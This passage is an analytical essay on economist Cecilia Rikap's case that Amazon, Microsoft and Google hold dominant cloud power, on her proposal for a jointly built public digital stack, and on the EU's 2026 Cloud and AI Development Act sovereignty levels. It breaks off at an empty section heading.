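# Cecilia Rikap's digital sovereignty proposals for Europe and the Global South

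## Why Rikap says states depend on three cloud companies

Digital sovereignty is the control that a state and its people have over the digital technologies they depend on. It matters more now that governments, like firms and universities, do much of their work in the cloud, using computing power, storage and software rented over the internet from a provider's data centres. Three US companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, receive well over half of global spending on cloud infrastructure.

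Cecilia Rikap is an Argentine economist who studies how large corporations gain power from knowledge and data. She is associate professor in economics and head of research at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, and a tenured researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. Her books include *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* and two from 2026, *Teoría de la dependencia digital* (a theory of digital dependency) and *The Rulers*. Since 2024 she has proposed that states jointly build a public alternative to the three companies' clouds. Her proposal is based on her account of how states came to need those clouds.

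### From renting to dependence

An organisation that wants to run software can buy its own servers, but it must then spend heavily before it has any users, and it loses money if none come. It can instead rent storage and processing power and pay only for what it uses, which providers call infrastructure as a service. In *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief for two foundations of the European centre-left, Rikap explains that renting turns a risky fixed cost into a variable one, which small organisations find hard to resist. But they have to keep paying for as long as they rent, and she describes start-ups as perpetual rent payers, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

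Rikap argues that the three cloud companies create dependence by renting out far more than machines. Renting alone would not trap customers, because they could switch to another supplier. In *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), an interview in the Green European Journal, she gives the example of Netflix, which looks like a simple streaming app but runs on thousands of separate digital services. Even a company of that size does not write all the code itself. Firms used to commission such software from suppliers, who tailored it to them at a higher price. Now they rent ready-made pieces in the cloud, which Rikap compares to a supermarket. Customers can use a service while connected but never get the code.

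A cloud company also sets the rules of the marketplace it owns. Software sellers come because the buyers are there, and both sides accept the company's conditions. Rikap grants that this is convenient, because a small business has only one set of rules to learn and the services it rents work together. In return, the company takes a share of what everyone else earns. In an early 2025 article, *L'irruption de DeepSeek, ou la nécessité de repenser la souveraineté numérique*, Rikap likened that share to a private tax on start-ups that want to sell through the cloud.

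Leaving a provider becomes expensive once an organisation has built its systems on that provider's databases, security tools and AI services, because it has to rebuild the connections among them and retrain its staff. Rikap called this lock-in "stickiness" when speaking to the French journalist Rémi Noyon in *Les géants du numérique sont des prédateurs de la connaissance* (2026), and said the companies do everything they can to increase it. There is good evidence for this outside her own work. *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, an article in the Financial Times, reports that competition authorities in Europe, the US, Australia and Japan have documented technical barriers to switching, excessive fees for moving data out and the bundling of cloud services with other products.

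The last step in Rikap's argument is that cloud providers can see how clients use their services. Companies use cloud software to plan their supply chains, forecast demand and monitor workers. A provider can learn from which services a client uses, and how heavily, without opening the client's files. If a retailer suddenly doubles its use of forecasting tools, for example, the provider has a clue to its plans. In the 2025 brief, Rikap says the three companies have a unique capacity to draw economic inferences of this kind about every organisation that has moved to their clouds. This point would be stronger with documented cases of a provider using such records against a client, because having the capacity doesn't show that a provider uses it.

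### Knowledge, chokepoints and the panopticon

Rikap calls firms of this type intellectual monopolies because they profit from lasting control over knowledge and data that many others helped to produce. Google Earth is one of her cases. Universities and public research organisations helped to develop the algorithms that analyse its images, but Google holds the image datasets and sells the results as services on its cloud. Clients rent access to parts of the system and never see the complete data or the code.

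Older corporations also depended on knowledge, but they tended to produce it themselves, as IBM did in its own laboratories. The cloud companies work through start-ups, suppliers and academic groups that they do not own. Christiaens argues in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies* that most books on Big Tech have missed this control over nominally independent organisations. By Rikap's count, Amazon, Microsoft and Google produce about 90% of their research jointly with others. Knowledge also flows out of the three companies, although *Knowledge predators* (2026), the review in Critical Takes, summarises her account as a one-way flow towards them. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI built a rival business on it.

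Rikap borrows two further terms from international relations. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used them in 2019 to explain how states exploit economic networks, and she applies them to corporations.

Chokepoint power is the ability to set conditions for a whole chain of producers by controlling one step that all of them need. Nvidia has it because developers of advanced AI need the chips it designs. This power can be enormous but narrow. In January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far less computing power to train, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day.

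Panopticon power comes from seeing what every participant in a network does while each participant sees only their own part. Rikap's everyday example is Unilever, which sells so many supermarket brands that it can observe several markets at once. A cloud owner has more of this power because it can see activity in almost any industry, while Unilever sees only the markets it sells in.

Rikap ranks the three cloud companies above Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, because in her account only they combine several chokepoints with the widest view. She told the Green European Journal that Nvidia is now trying to get its own cloud by offering its chips through data centres independent of the three, which she takes as a sign of how much the cloud matters. Nvidia's move does show that, but it also shows that a rich enough supplier can try to bypass the three companies, which fits less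 well with the idea that they control the whole chain.

### The evidence and its limits

In the 2025 brief, Rikap put the three companies' share of the world's public cloud market at around 65%. ("Public" here means open to any paying customer, not publicly owned.) She noted that the regulator Ofcom estimated their share in the United Kingdom could be near 80%. *The Rulers*, published in August 2026, goes well beyond market shares. Its publisher, Verso, says Rikap drew on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open-source software, AI conferences and patents.

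Market shares show how revenue is divided among companies, but not how hard it would be for a client to leave or who sets the rules. The three companies' combined share is still the right figure for a finance ministry in Madrid or Montevideo to look at, because all three answer to the same foreign government. It is less suitable as a measure of market power, because the three compete with each other, and a firm unhappy with Amazon can take its next project to Microsoft.

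Interviews can reveal why managers accept terms they dislike, which no public dataset records, but people inside the largest corporations cannot speak for the hospitals and town halls that rent from them. Joint papers and investments show who works with whom, but not who chose the research topic. A university group that publishes with Google may have picked its own question and welcomed the computing power. To establish that the companies steer research, one would want evidence that laboratories change direction after a partnership begins, and do so more than similar laboratories without such a partner.

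Reviewers have mostly been persuaded. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) praises the book as exhaustive and original, but calls it "a bold claim" that the three companies can control nearly every organisation and nation reliant on AI. In a notice on Penguin Random House's page for *The Rulers*, Alex Shephard of The New Republic finds Rikap persuasive on the limits of antitrust policy against companies of this size. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and Critical Takes campaigns on corporate power, so much of the praise comes from readers who already shared Rikap's concern, and it does not amount to a check of the data.

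### What Rikap means by sovereignty

Rikap's definition of digital sovereignty has shifted over three years. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Rikap, Durand and three colleagues borrowed a definition from legal scholarship. It describes digital sovereignty as the right and ability of political entities to autonomously use and control the assets and digital services that significantly affect democracy, the economy and society. They added that pure sovereignty does not exist in a globalised world and that it is "more a matter of degree". In the 2025 brief, Rikap defined digital sovereignty as democratic control by states and their people of the technologies essential to their lives and self-government. She wrote that this requires being able to understand and develop technology as well as use it. The change is one of emphasis, since the 2024 text already mentioned democratic control.

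According to the newspaper El Cronista, by 2026 Rikap was using a list of three dimensions: which technologies a country produces, who has access to its data, and where the infrastructure that processes the data is physically located.

These definitions can give different answers. China does well on the 2026 checklist because it produces its own models and runs its own clouds, and only the word "democratic" rules it out. Rikap rejects the Chinese arrangement as another alliance of state and corporate power. Under the 2025 wording, a country whose parliament openly debated the matter and voted to rent from Amazon on good terms would arguably be sovereign, at least until it tried to reverse that decision. The 2024 idea that sovereignty comes in degrees is the most useful for policy, because it lets a government consider which dependences are worth removing.

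The same concern with capacity underlies Rikap's claim to El Cronista that governments could operate without Big Tech but no longer know how to. Presumably, an agency that rents a finished service has little reason to employ people who could build or run one, so after some years only the provider has the knowledge. The dependence she describes is acquired, which matters for her programme because people can relearn a lost skill. She gave no figures on public engineers or failed migrations to support this generalisation. Her 2025 brief lists some exceptions, including the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which decided to run on open-source technology, and two Danish cities that moved away from Microsoft Office. Replacing office programs is a smaller job than replacing a cloud, but these cases suggest that some governments have kept more of their technical knowledge than others.

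### The diagnosis in late 2026

The cloud market has grown so fast since the 2025 brief that a company's revenue can change greatly even when its market share changes little. Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3* show that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Over that year, Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%, giving the three a combined 61%. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, after 62% and 61% in the two preceding years.

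Rikap's 65% refers to the public cloud, a narrower market than the one behind the 61% figure, so the difference between them does not show a fall. The three companies have long held a larger share of the public cloud; IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy* put it at 72% in 2022. On a like-for-like basis, their share had been rising slowly but has now dipped slightly. Their combined reported cloud revenue for the quarter was about $110 billion, up from roughly $71 billion a year earlier, so their sales grew about as fast as the market.

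The smaller companies in the market have changed. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, now has 3% of the market. Anthropic has 2%, as does CoreWeave, one of several newer firms that rent out computing power, and OpenAI has about 1%. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

AI developers are therefore beginning to sell cloud services themselves, but Synergy's ranking measures only sales, so a ranked company may be using another company's machines. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) describes Anthropic's business as highly dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the same company can both sell cloud services and rent them. Rikap had gone further in early 2025, when she judged that operating outside the three clouds had become impossible for OpenAI, Anthropic and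 Mistral. With several other sellers of AI computing power now growing quickly, "impossible" looks too strong, even if leaving remains costly. These alternatives don't help a European or Latin American government very much, because a move from Amazon to SpaceX, for example, would still leave it dependent on a US company.

Rikap argues that a cheap new model brings Amazon, Microsoft and Google more customers, because they make their money mainly from the cloud, where developers build, sell and use models, rather than from selling models. She made this argument within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model for anyone to copy and run. That release had seemed to undercut the idea that a few American companies control access to AI.

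By 4 February 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud clients, as Campus Technology reported in *AWS, Microsoft, Google, Others Make DeepSeek-R1 AI Model Available on Their Platforms* (2025). They charged only for the computing resources clients used, whereas they charged for models such as Meta's Llama 3 by the amount of text. Victor, in *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek*, saw the move as a way to boost their server rental business. The model had become nearly free, but clients still paid to rent the machines, much as Rikap's account would suggest. Rikap had also thought companies and governments were unlikely to process their data with DeepSeek because of distrust of China. That forecast fared worse, as the three providers were soon marketing the model to such customers.

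Her reply also leaves out that users do not have to run a model on the clouds that sell it. Any organisation with suitable hardware can download the files and run the model itself, and then the cloud owner collects no rent and cannot see how the model is used. Rikap partly concedes this when she treats DeepSeek's low costs as an opportunity for publicly developed AI. To take that opportunity, a government needs data centres it controls and people who know how to run them.

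## The public digital stack proposed in 2024 and 2025

Rikap wants states to jointly build such data centres, along with the software, AI models and marketplace that would run on them. She calls this combination a public-led digital stack. A stack is the set of layers that a digital service needs, from undersea cables and computers up to the application on a screen. Rikap and four co-authors published the first full plan in December 2024 in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, drawing on contributions from more than 40 people and organisations. They called it an interrelated plan, "not a menu from which to choose a few items". They argued that a public payment system built on its own would become one more service running on the commercial clouds.

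The 2024 plan was meant for any coalition of willing governments. In her September 2025 brief, Rikap adapted it to the European Union and filled several gaps. She named institutions that could serve as models for a research agency, said who should sit on the governing body and addressed chip supply. She also suggested starting with a single sector, such as healthcare or education.

Starting with a single sector partly answers the complaint that such plans are too big to begin. Mügge (2026) argues in *Making digital sovereignty tractable* that governments should rank their digital dependencies and remove them one at a time. Building the stack for Rikap's single sector would be a smaller task than building it for a whole public administration, but it would still require every layer at once.

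### The five parts

The bottom layer is public data centres, connected by public networks. In the 2024 plan, non-profit international consortia would run them and rent out storage and processing power, as commercial cloud providers do. Rikap's 2026 report for the think tank Common Wealth, *US Big Tech and the US Government*, suggests a quicker way to begin, by turning existing state-owned telecommunications and software companies into a consortium.

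Rikap thinks data centres alone would fail because they replace only one of the things cloud providers sell. The EU is funding "AI factories", public supercomputers on which start-ups can train models. Rikap argued in *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet* (2024) that those start-ups will still have to sell on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because that is where the customers are. The second part of her proposal is therefore a public marketplace where organisations can sell software, models and computing time or share them freely.

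Rikap wants this marketplace to keep much of the appeal of commercial clouds. She rejects purely decentralised designs such as Gaia-X, a European project to link many providers' systems, because they require more skill from users than renting everything in one place. Her marketplace would also have one set of rules, but a public body would write them.

The next part of the stack is the platforms that she thinks everyone now needs: search engines, online marketplaces, social media and foundation models (large AI models that others adapt to many uses). Public institutions would run these platforms as utilities and keep the code open so that anyone could build on it. Not all of them would need to be international. Rikap and her colleagues thought online shopping could work locally, while hospitals might share data through a national or regional platform.

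A research agency would develop and update the stack. Rikap takes inspiration from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and INRIA, France's national institute for digital research, because building frontier models requires hundreds of scientists on long projects. Unlike CERN and INRIA, her agency would employ enough social scientists and humanities scholars to influence which models it builds. It would also agree its priorities with users such as hospitals and schools. CERN is an encouraging model for shared funding but a poor guide to recruitment, because particle physicists have few other places to do their experiments, while AI companies compete hard for the people this agency would need.

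The fifth part is guaranteed demand. Rikap wants all public purchasing of digital products and services to go through the stack, and the 2024 plan called for ending government contracts with Big Tech as soon as legally possible. Such a guarantee makes commercial sense. According to berthub.eu's *But how to get to that European cloud?*, businesses will not naturally buy unproven cloud services. A health service that committed to a new provider for years would give it income and experience.

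Europe would still depend on foreign chips. Rikap sees little chance of it catching up in the short or medium term with Nvidia in designing AI processors, or with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in making them. She proposes that the stack, universities and other European organisations buy chips together, which would "partially mitigate" the disadvantage. A joint order might bring a lower price or earlier delivery, but it would not help against a US export ban.

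### Who would govern the stack, and who could sell on it

Rikap wants a democratic governing body for each public institution and enterprise in the stack. Trade unions, independent civil society organisations, the research agency and the contributing governments would all have representatives, but companies would not. Each body would be publicly funded but autonomous, and its members would leave at different times so that experience passes from one group to the next.

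Rikap's list of members leaves out hospitals and schools, which would have to use the stack, although the research agency would consult them. She also does not say how many votes each group would have or who would decide whether an organisation counts as independent. Governments that pay for data centres will probably expect a say in proportion to their contribution, so the voting rules could matter more than the membership.

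Private firms would work in what Rikap calls the competition layer, above the public infrastructure and platforms. They could sell proprietary applications there if they met legal and environmental standards. Free software projects would get public money to fill gaps in the stack. Cooperatives and non-profit groups, part of what she calls the digital solidarity economy, would get preferential funding and access to public tools.

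By 2026 she insisted that open-source software could not provide the alternative by itself. In the Common Wealth report, she argues that almost any program now needs a cloud to run on or to reach buyers, and that programmers are too small a group to decide what society needs. Some activists are warier of the state than Rikap is. MTST, a Brazilian housing movement that also teaches coding, practises "popular digital sovereignty", which the AI Now Institute describes as communities working on technology "with, beyond, despite, and against the state". Such a movement could share its software on Rikap's marketplace, but it would have to trust a publicly run system to treat the state's critics fairly.

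### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

Suppose a public hospital wants software that flags possible tumours on chest scans. Today it might rent the tool from a start-up through a commercial cloud. Under the proposal, the research agency would develop an open health model, and the start-up could adapt it and sell the finished tool on the public marketplace.

| | Renting through a commercial cloud | Using the public-led stack |
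|---|---|---|
| Servers | Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns them | A public enterprise owns them |
| Data | The hospital is responsible for its records but stores them on the provider's machines | The hospital stores its records in a public data centre, and a public agency looks after an anonymised pool for research |
| Model | The supplier owns it, and the hospital never gets the code | The underlying health model is open, though a firm may own the application built on it |
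| Fees | The hospital pays for use, and the cloud company takes a share of the supplier's income | The hospital pays the supplier, while taxes and perhaps usage charges cover the public layers |

The hospital would gain most when changing suppliers. A new supplier could build on the same open model and use the same records, so the hospital would not have to move everything to another cloud. Outside researchers could also check how well the underlying model works for different groups of patients.

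Under public ownership, someone would still have to test the tool on patients, get it approved as a medical device and take responsibility for its errors. If the start-up kept its own application closed, the hospital could come to depend on that firm instead. Rikap doesn't say what the marketplace would charge, so it is unclear whether the hospital would pay less than it does now.

### Data, research and taxes

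A tool for reading scans must be trained on many scans, and the largest technology companies hold much of the world's useful data. Rikap would require these companies to share the data they extract from Europe. A public data agency could manage this data and give public projects access to data the state already holds.

The governing principle is data solidarity, a commitment to share data across organisations and borders for the common good. People would have to know what the agency collects and who may see it, and give permission. Rikap and colleagues had argued that individual control over personal data leaves most of the problem unsolved, because data is usually meaningful only when combined. Asking each patient for permission restores some of that control and protects patients, but if older people or migrants refuse more often than others, a model trained on the remaining scans may work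 less well for them.

Another measure, which would be easier to introduce, would require every company with a public contract to give the public sector the data it gathered while providing the service, in an editable format. In the hospital's case, that could include a record of each time a radiologist corrected the software. Those corrections would help a competing supplier improve its own tool. The hospital can demand them when it signs the contract, while it still has bargaining power.

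The 2024 plan would also set conditions on technology companies' use of publicly funded research, including public access to the resulting models and data. In 2025, Rikap went further and proposed that institutions receiving European funds should refuse Big Tech's money and services for their research. But a university laboratory that gave up Google's computers before the public ones were ready might have to stop work.

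Rikap would also give the state a golden share, which can outvote all other shares in certain circumstances, in the European subsidiaries of large digital companies. She hopes governments would use it to inspect algorithms before companies release them. But a vote in a subsidiary gives only limited power over code that the parent company writes and keeps in the United States.

To help pay for the stack, Rikap suggests taxes on digital services and levies on the data that large platforms collect for free. In 2024 she and her colleagues had proposed a tax on data revenue that took account of how many people in a country are online and for how long. She calls the costs of the stack substantial but gives no total. Her example of a digital tax, in the province of Buenos Aires, raised only $14.5 million between 2021 and 2024, at a low rate. A European tax would bring in far more, but according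 to the Common Wealth report, Donald Trump threatened the EU in June 2026 with 100% tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax.

### Public ownership or break-ups

Rikap thinks the usual remedies for a company with too much power, breaking it up or helping its competitors, cannot work for the whole stack because parts of it are natural monopolies, markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can. If keeping a search engine's index of the web up to date cost €10 billion a year, however many people used it, two engines sharing the same users would spend €20 billion to answer questions that one could answer for €10 billion. Search engines also improve with use, so the largest tends to pull further ahead.

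She adds that companies can keep cooperating after a break-up. Microsoft and OpenAI were separate firms when they shared knowledge to develop ChatGPT, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Ant Group still combine data although they are legally separate. She supports some break-ups but does not want them to be the main policy. The 2024 plan by Rikap and colleagues addressed her objection by calling for Meta to give up Instagram and WhatsApp under firm rules against sharing data afterwards. It is unknown whether regulators could enforce such rules. US courts have since rejected the case against Meta's purchases and did not order Google to sell any business in its search case.

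The natural-monopoly argument is strongest for search. It is weaker for AI models, which are expensive to train but are still developed by several competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. These companies may be wasting money by duplicating work, but none has become the sole supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also still compete in the cloud market.

A private company can own and run even a true natural monopoly while a regulator controls its prices and terms, as many countries do with electricity grids. Rikap and colleagues accepted this option for search, with rules on advertising prices or a duty to license the algorithms, but preferred a public service. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) compares the cloud to energy and telecommunications and says it lacks similar rules on market concentration, fair access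 and the ability of systems to work together. Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* warns that support for local clouds will fail without a wider strategy against the dominant companies.

Rikap's better reason for public ownership is that she wants to change what the technology is for. A price regulator can stop Google from overcharging but cannot easily make it develop a model for public hospitals. This is a case for a public research programme and some public infrastructure, but it does not require the state to own a search engine or a social network.

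### Surveillance, exclusive purchasing and the law

Rikap and colleagues expected the objection that a government could use a system holding the whole public sector's records to watch its citizens. They wanted an enforceable international agreement against using digital technology for surveillance, and a ban on AI in decisions about welfare, immigration and the management of workers. They also thought joint ownership would stop any one government from taking over the stack.

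Joint ownership would make a takeover harder, but police in the country where a data centre is located could still search it with a warrant. Hospitals would be better protected if they held their own encryption keys, because the operator could not then read stored records even if ordered to. Companies could also try to influence the stack from inside. Gaia-X admitted Microsoft and Amazon as members, and AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed* reports bitter battles within the association. Rikap's proposal addresses that danger by excluding companies from the governing bodies, but they could still lobby the governments that sit on them.

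Under exclusive purchasing, a hospital could not buy a better diagnostic tool from outside the stack, even if the stack's own tool was poor. The stack's managers would also have less reason to improve it, since their largest customers could not leave. Rikap says in the same brief that the stack "will not fully replace Big Tech". This is consistent with exclusive purchasing if private companies and citizens keep their choice while public bodies lose theirs, but that would leave the people who run schools and hospitals with the least choice.

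The rule's strictness would depend on who may sell in the marketplace. Under the 2025 brief, any service that meets the standards may be sold there, which on a plain reading could include Microsoft's. Hospitals would then keep most of their choice, but much of their old dependence on Big Tech could return through the public marketplace. If the aim is still to end Big Tech contracts, the marketplace must exclude those companies, but the brief contains no rule for doing so. In the 2026 Common Wealth report, Rikap makes a looser request, that governments use purchasing to steer technology towards public value.

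European law would make a strict version difficult. Public bodies generally have to open large contracts to competition and treat bidders equally. However, they can buy without a tender from a company they jointly control if it does more than 80% of its work for them and, as a rule, has no private shareholders. Public data centres might qualify at first, but they would lose the exemption if start-ups and other private customers came to account for a fifth of their business. Applications from private companies would need a tender in any case. The EU may loosen these limits, since Open Future lists a revision of the procurement rules among the EU's coming legislation.

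A less restrictive rule could achieve much of what Rikap wants. The Asset's *Time for governments to work towards digital sovereignty* recommends that every public contract require open standards, audit rights and compatibility with other suppliers' systems. For critical systems, the supplier would also deposit its source code with a third party. The hospital could then choose any supplier that accepted these terms. This rule would do less to guarantee customers for a new public cloud, so governments might combine it with a fixed minimum of purchases from the stack.

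### Whether public models could be good enough

The cost of training a leading AI model has risen far faster than public research budgets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $2.1 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about $1 billion for models trained in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion for the next generation.

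In 2024, the European Commission planned to spend €3.3 billion on AI factories by 2027. Rikap pointed out that Microsoft alone had promised $4.7 billion for Italy over two years, though she considered the small budget the least of the plan's problems. It looks like a larger problem now, since the budget would cover about two days of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

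Governments have also divided their spending among too many projects. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) finds that public projects produced useful models for particular languages, but resources were split so far that none had enough computing power for a frontier model. Rikap's single agency would correct this, but it would still have to recruit engineers. She wrote in 2024 that the best AI engineers would not leave their jobs in large numbers for a European research grant. The December 2024 roadmap relied on good resources and a sense of purpose to bring them back. In an earlier article, *Enclosing the internet*, Rikap conceded that Europe would probably never catch up with the leading cloud providers.

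The evidence is much better for narrower tasks. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a rival to the Portuguese government's chatbot. A large technology company runs the government's chatbot, which answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. The rival used small open models on a local machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. For each question, it searched the government's web pages and gave the most relevant ones to the model, which wrote the answer. The researchers prepared 146 plain questions and a wordier version of each, including some that the chatbot should decline. They concluded that small models could match the commercial service on such well-defined tasks.

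A public agency could plausibly adapt an open model for a narrow task, such as looking up how to apply for housing or, though this is harder, reading one type of chest scan. At current levels of public spending, the general models and search engine in Rikap's plan would lag well behind the best commercial ones. An adequate model that nobody can switch off still has some value, since in 2026 the US Department of Commerce temporarily banned foreign use of some of Anthropic's models.

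The agency would need a permanent budget for upkeep as well as money for training. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software that lets people run AI models on their own machines, argues that an open model does not stay open in practice if that software depends on volunteers and unstable funding. If a hospital relied on a public diagnostic tool, engineers would have to maintain the tool for as long as doctors used it.

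## Rikap and Europe's sovereignty plans, 2025 to 2026

European governments had a new reason to consider such spending in 2025. After Donald Trump returned to office, many feared that a US president could order American companies to switch off services that European states rely on. The European Commission was itself exposed, since only 1% of its own cloud ran on a European supplier, OVHcloud, according to Stokel-Walker's *Europe Tried to Take Control of Its Digital Stack in 2025* (2025).

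In February 2025 the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung published the EuroStack report, a plan for European supply of cloud, AI, chips and software at an estimated cost of €300 billion. The report lists Rikap among its experts, but that does not make her responsible for the plan or its estimated cost. Her September brief cites the plan as one of several road maps. A campaign by European technology companies also uses the name EuroStack. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who speaks for that campaign, rejects both the €300 billion plan and the idea that the public sector should lead.

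### The Commission's plans of 2025

The Commission's own programme, the AI Continent Action Plan, includes the AI factories and covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and simpler regulation. Rikap objects to the whole plan, as she does to the factories, because it would provide machines and trained people but no marketplace outside the American clouds. She points out that even DeepSeek and Meta, which have their own processors, depend on those clouds to sell their models as a service. A start-up that had borrowed time on a public supercomputer would be in a weaker position than either. Gaia-X tries to offer an alternative to a single company's cloud, but Rikap thinks it requires too much of users.

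She also doubts the economic case for the action plan. The brief states that AI adoption should raise productivity across the economy by less than 0.53% over ten years. The figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose model adds up the expected savings on tasks that AI can do. His forecast was defensible in 2025, but it relied on early experiments with AI assistants. AI systems can now do much longer and harder work, so 0.53% is no longer a safe upper limit. The right number is still unknown because national statistics will take years to show the effect.

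Rikap's main concern is who collects the income from AI, which matters more if AI raises productivity a great deal, so her programme does not depend on the low estimate of AI's productivity gains. She argues that part of measured US productivity is already value captured from the rest of the world. With larger gains, however, public bodies would lose more by using a public model that lagged behind the commercial ones.

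The brief uses the International Criminal Court as its example of political danger. Citing a newsletter, Rikap writes that Microsoft closed the court's account at the US government's request and that this "completely paralysed" its work. In an interview with AK EUROPA, the digital policy expert Justin Nogarede says more narrowly that Microsoft shut off the chief prosecutor's email after US pressure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied in June 2025 that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. Nogarede's and Smith's claims can both be true, because one official can lose an account while the institution keeps its own. Rikap's claim is overstated, but even Nogarede's is worrying for any public body whose staff could come under US sanctions.

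### Four levels of sovereignty

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package. Its main cloud law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), would grade cloud services by sovereignty and require public bodies to choose a grade suited to the risk. In the explanatory text, the Commission accepts much of Rikap's diagnosis. It says that three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market and warns that decisions taken abroad could interrupt services.

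The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for each level.

| Level | Main conditions | Can a US-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. It assesses itself. | Yes |
| 2 | The provider's staff also work in the EU, and an independent auditor checks the service. | Yes, if it can prevent foreign owners and governments from reading data or interrupting the service |
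| 3 | Staff must be EU citizens. | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country |
| 4 | No foreign company may control the design or upkeep of the software. | No |

In *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* (2026), Rikap and Vali Stan, a research fellow on a project at Common Wealth and Rikap's institute, argue that even level 4 leaves room for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their argument depends on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. In their reading, a European subsidiary qualifies if it is formally separate from its American parent, even though the parent still owns it.

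That describes level 2 well but does not fit level 4. CADA uses the European Defence Fund's definition of control, which is the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Auditors would examine who holds at least 5% of the shares or votes, who appoints the directors and who can veto strategic decisions. They would also look for loans or long supply contracts that give an outsider similar influence. A wholly owned Microsoft subsidiary would fail this test even if all its directors were European, because Microsoft could replace them.

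A US company could still hold a minority stake that gave it no say in strategy. Control is the right test for a ministry that fears a shutdown, because the ministry needs to know who can give orders. But Rikap also cares who profits, and a minority owner would still receive its share.

Level 3 leaves more room for American technology. A European company could run a cloud on software licensed from an American one, provided that auditors could inspect the code of security-relevant components and the company had a plan for switching to other software. According to a note in the annexes, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify, apparently at this level. The American partner would earn licence fees and decide how its product developed, which is close to the dependence Rikap describes. Level 4 rules out this arrangement for software, but the criteria do not cover hardware at any level,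 so even a Level 4 cloud could run on Nvidia's chips.

The Commission could also let US-controlled providers into level 3 by recognising the United States. To qualify, a country must have no measures that force providers to interrupt a service or apply foreign sanctions, and none that hold back the most advanced technology. The United States would struggle to meet these conditions. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended nine days after the Commission unveiled its package. But the Commission would decide, and Trump was threatening tariffs over European digital taxes at the time.

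### Microsoft's promises and the proposal

Rikap and Stan say that CADA does not stop providers from giving foreign governments access to European data. They quote part of a list in the annexes, under which a foreign-controlled provider would supply a record of such requests and its replies. But the list also includes evidence that the provider is legally, technically and operationally unable to comply, and confirmation that it refused the request. The list is only guidance for auditors, but the level 2 criteria separately require the provider to prevent foreign access. An auditor who applied those criteria strictly would demand a lot from any company with an American parent.

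This also weakens the comparison Rikap and Stan draw with Microsoft. In April 2025 Smith promised data centre operations in 16 European countries by 2027 and a board of European nationals to oversee Microsoft's European entities. He said the company would challenge in court any order to suspend services to European governments, and that if it lost, partners such as SAP and Orange could use back-up copies of its code to keep services running. Rikap and Stan argue that these promises match the Commission's proposal so closely that they cast doubt on the Commission's independence.

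The promises match the requirements on location, and several would help Microsoft at levels 1 and 2. However, a US court might uphold an order that Microsoft has promised to fight. Level 2 requires the provider to prevent the interruption altogether. Microsoft could perhaps do this through its arrangement with partners, but only if they could run the service without Microsoft. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), published by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, finds that American "sovereign clouds" fail to address Europe's main concerns about confidentiality and continuity of service.

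The resemblance is also weak evidence of influence. Microsoft and the Commission were both responding to the same fear of a shutdown, and Microsoft could easily have anticipated the coming rules. Rikap and Stan's better example is an earlier law, on which they say lobbyists succeeded in keeping data centres' electricity and water use confidential. To show the same for CADA, they would need records of meetings, or drafts that changed after those meetings.

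Their broader conclusion, that CADA is compatible with more public spending on Big Tech, is better supported than their reading of level 4. Whether it proves right depends on how many services governments assign to each level. Euronews (2026) explains that each member state would have a year to assess the risks of its public services' cloud use and would repeat the assessment every two years. If a government puts its tax office at level 4 and everything else at level 1 or 2, most of its cloud spending could still go to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

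Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a closer legal reading in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. They argue that the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem, and that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public purchasing build an open European stack.

### What governments have bought

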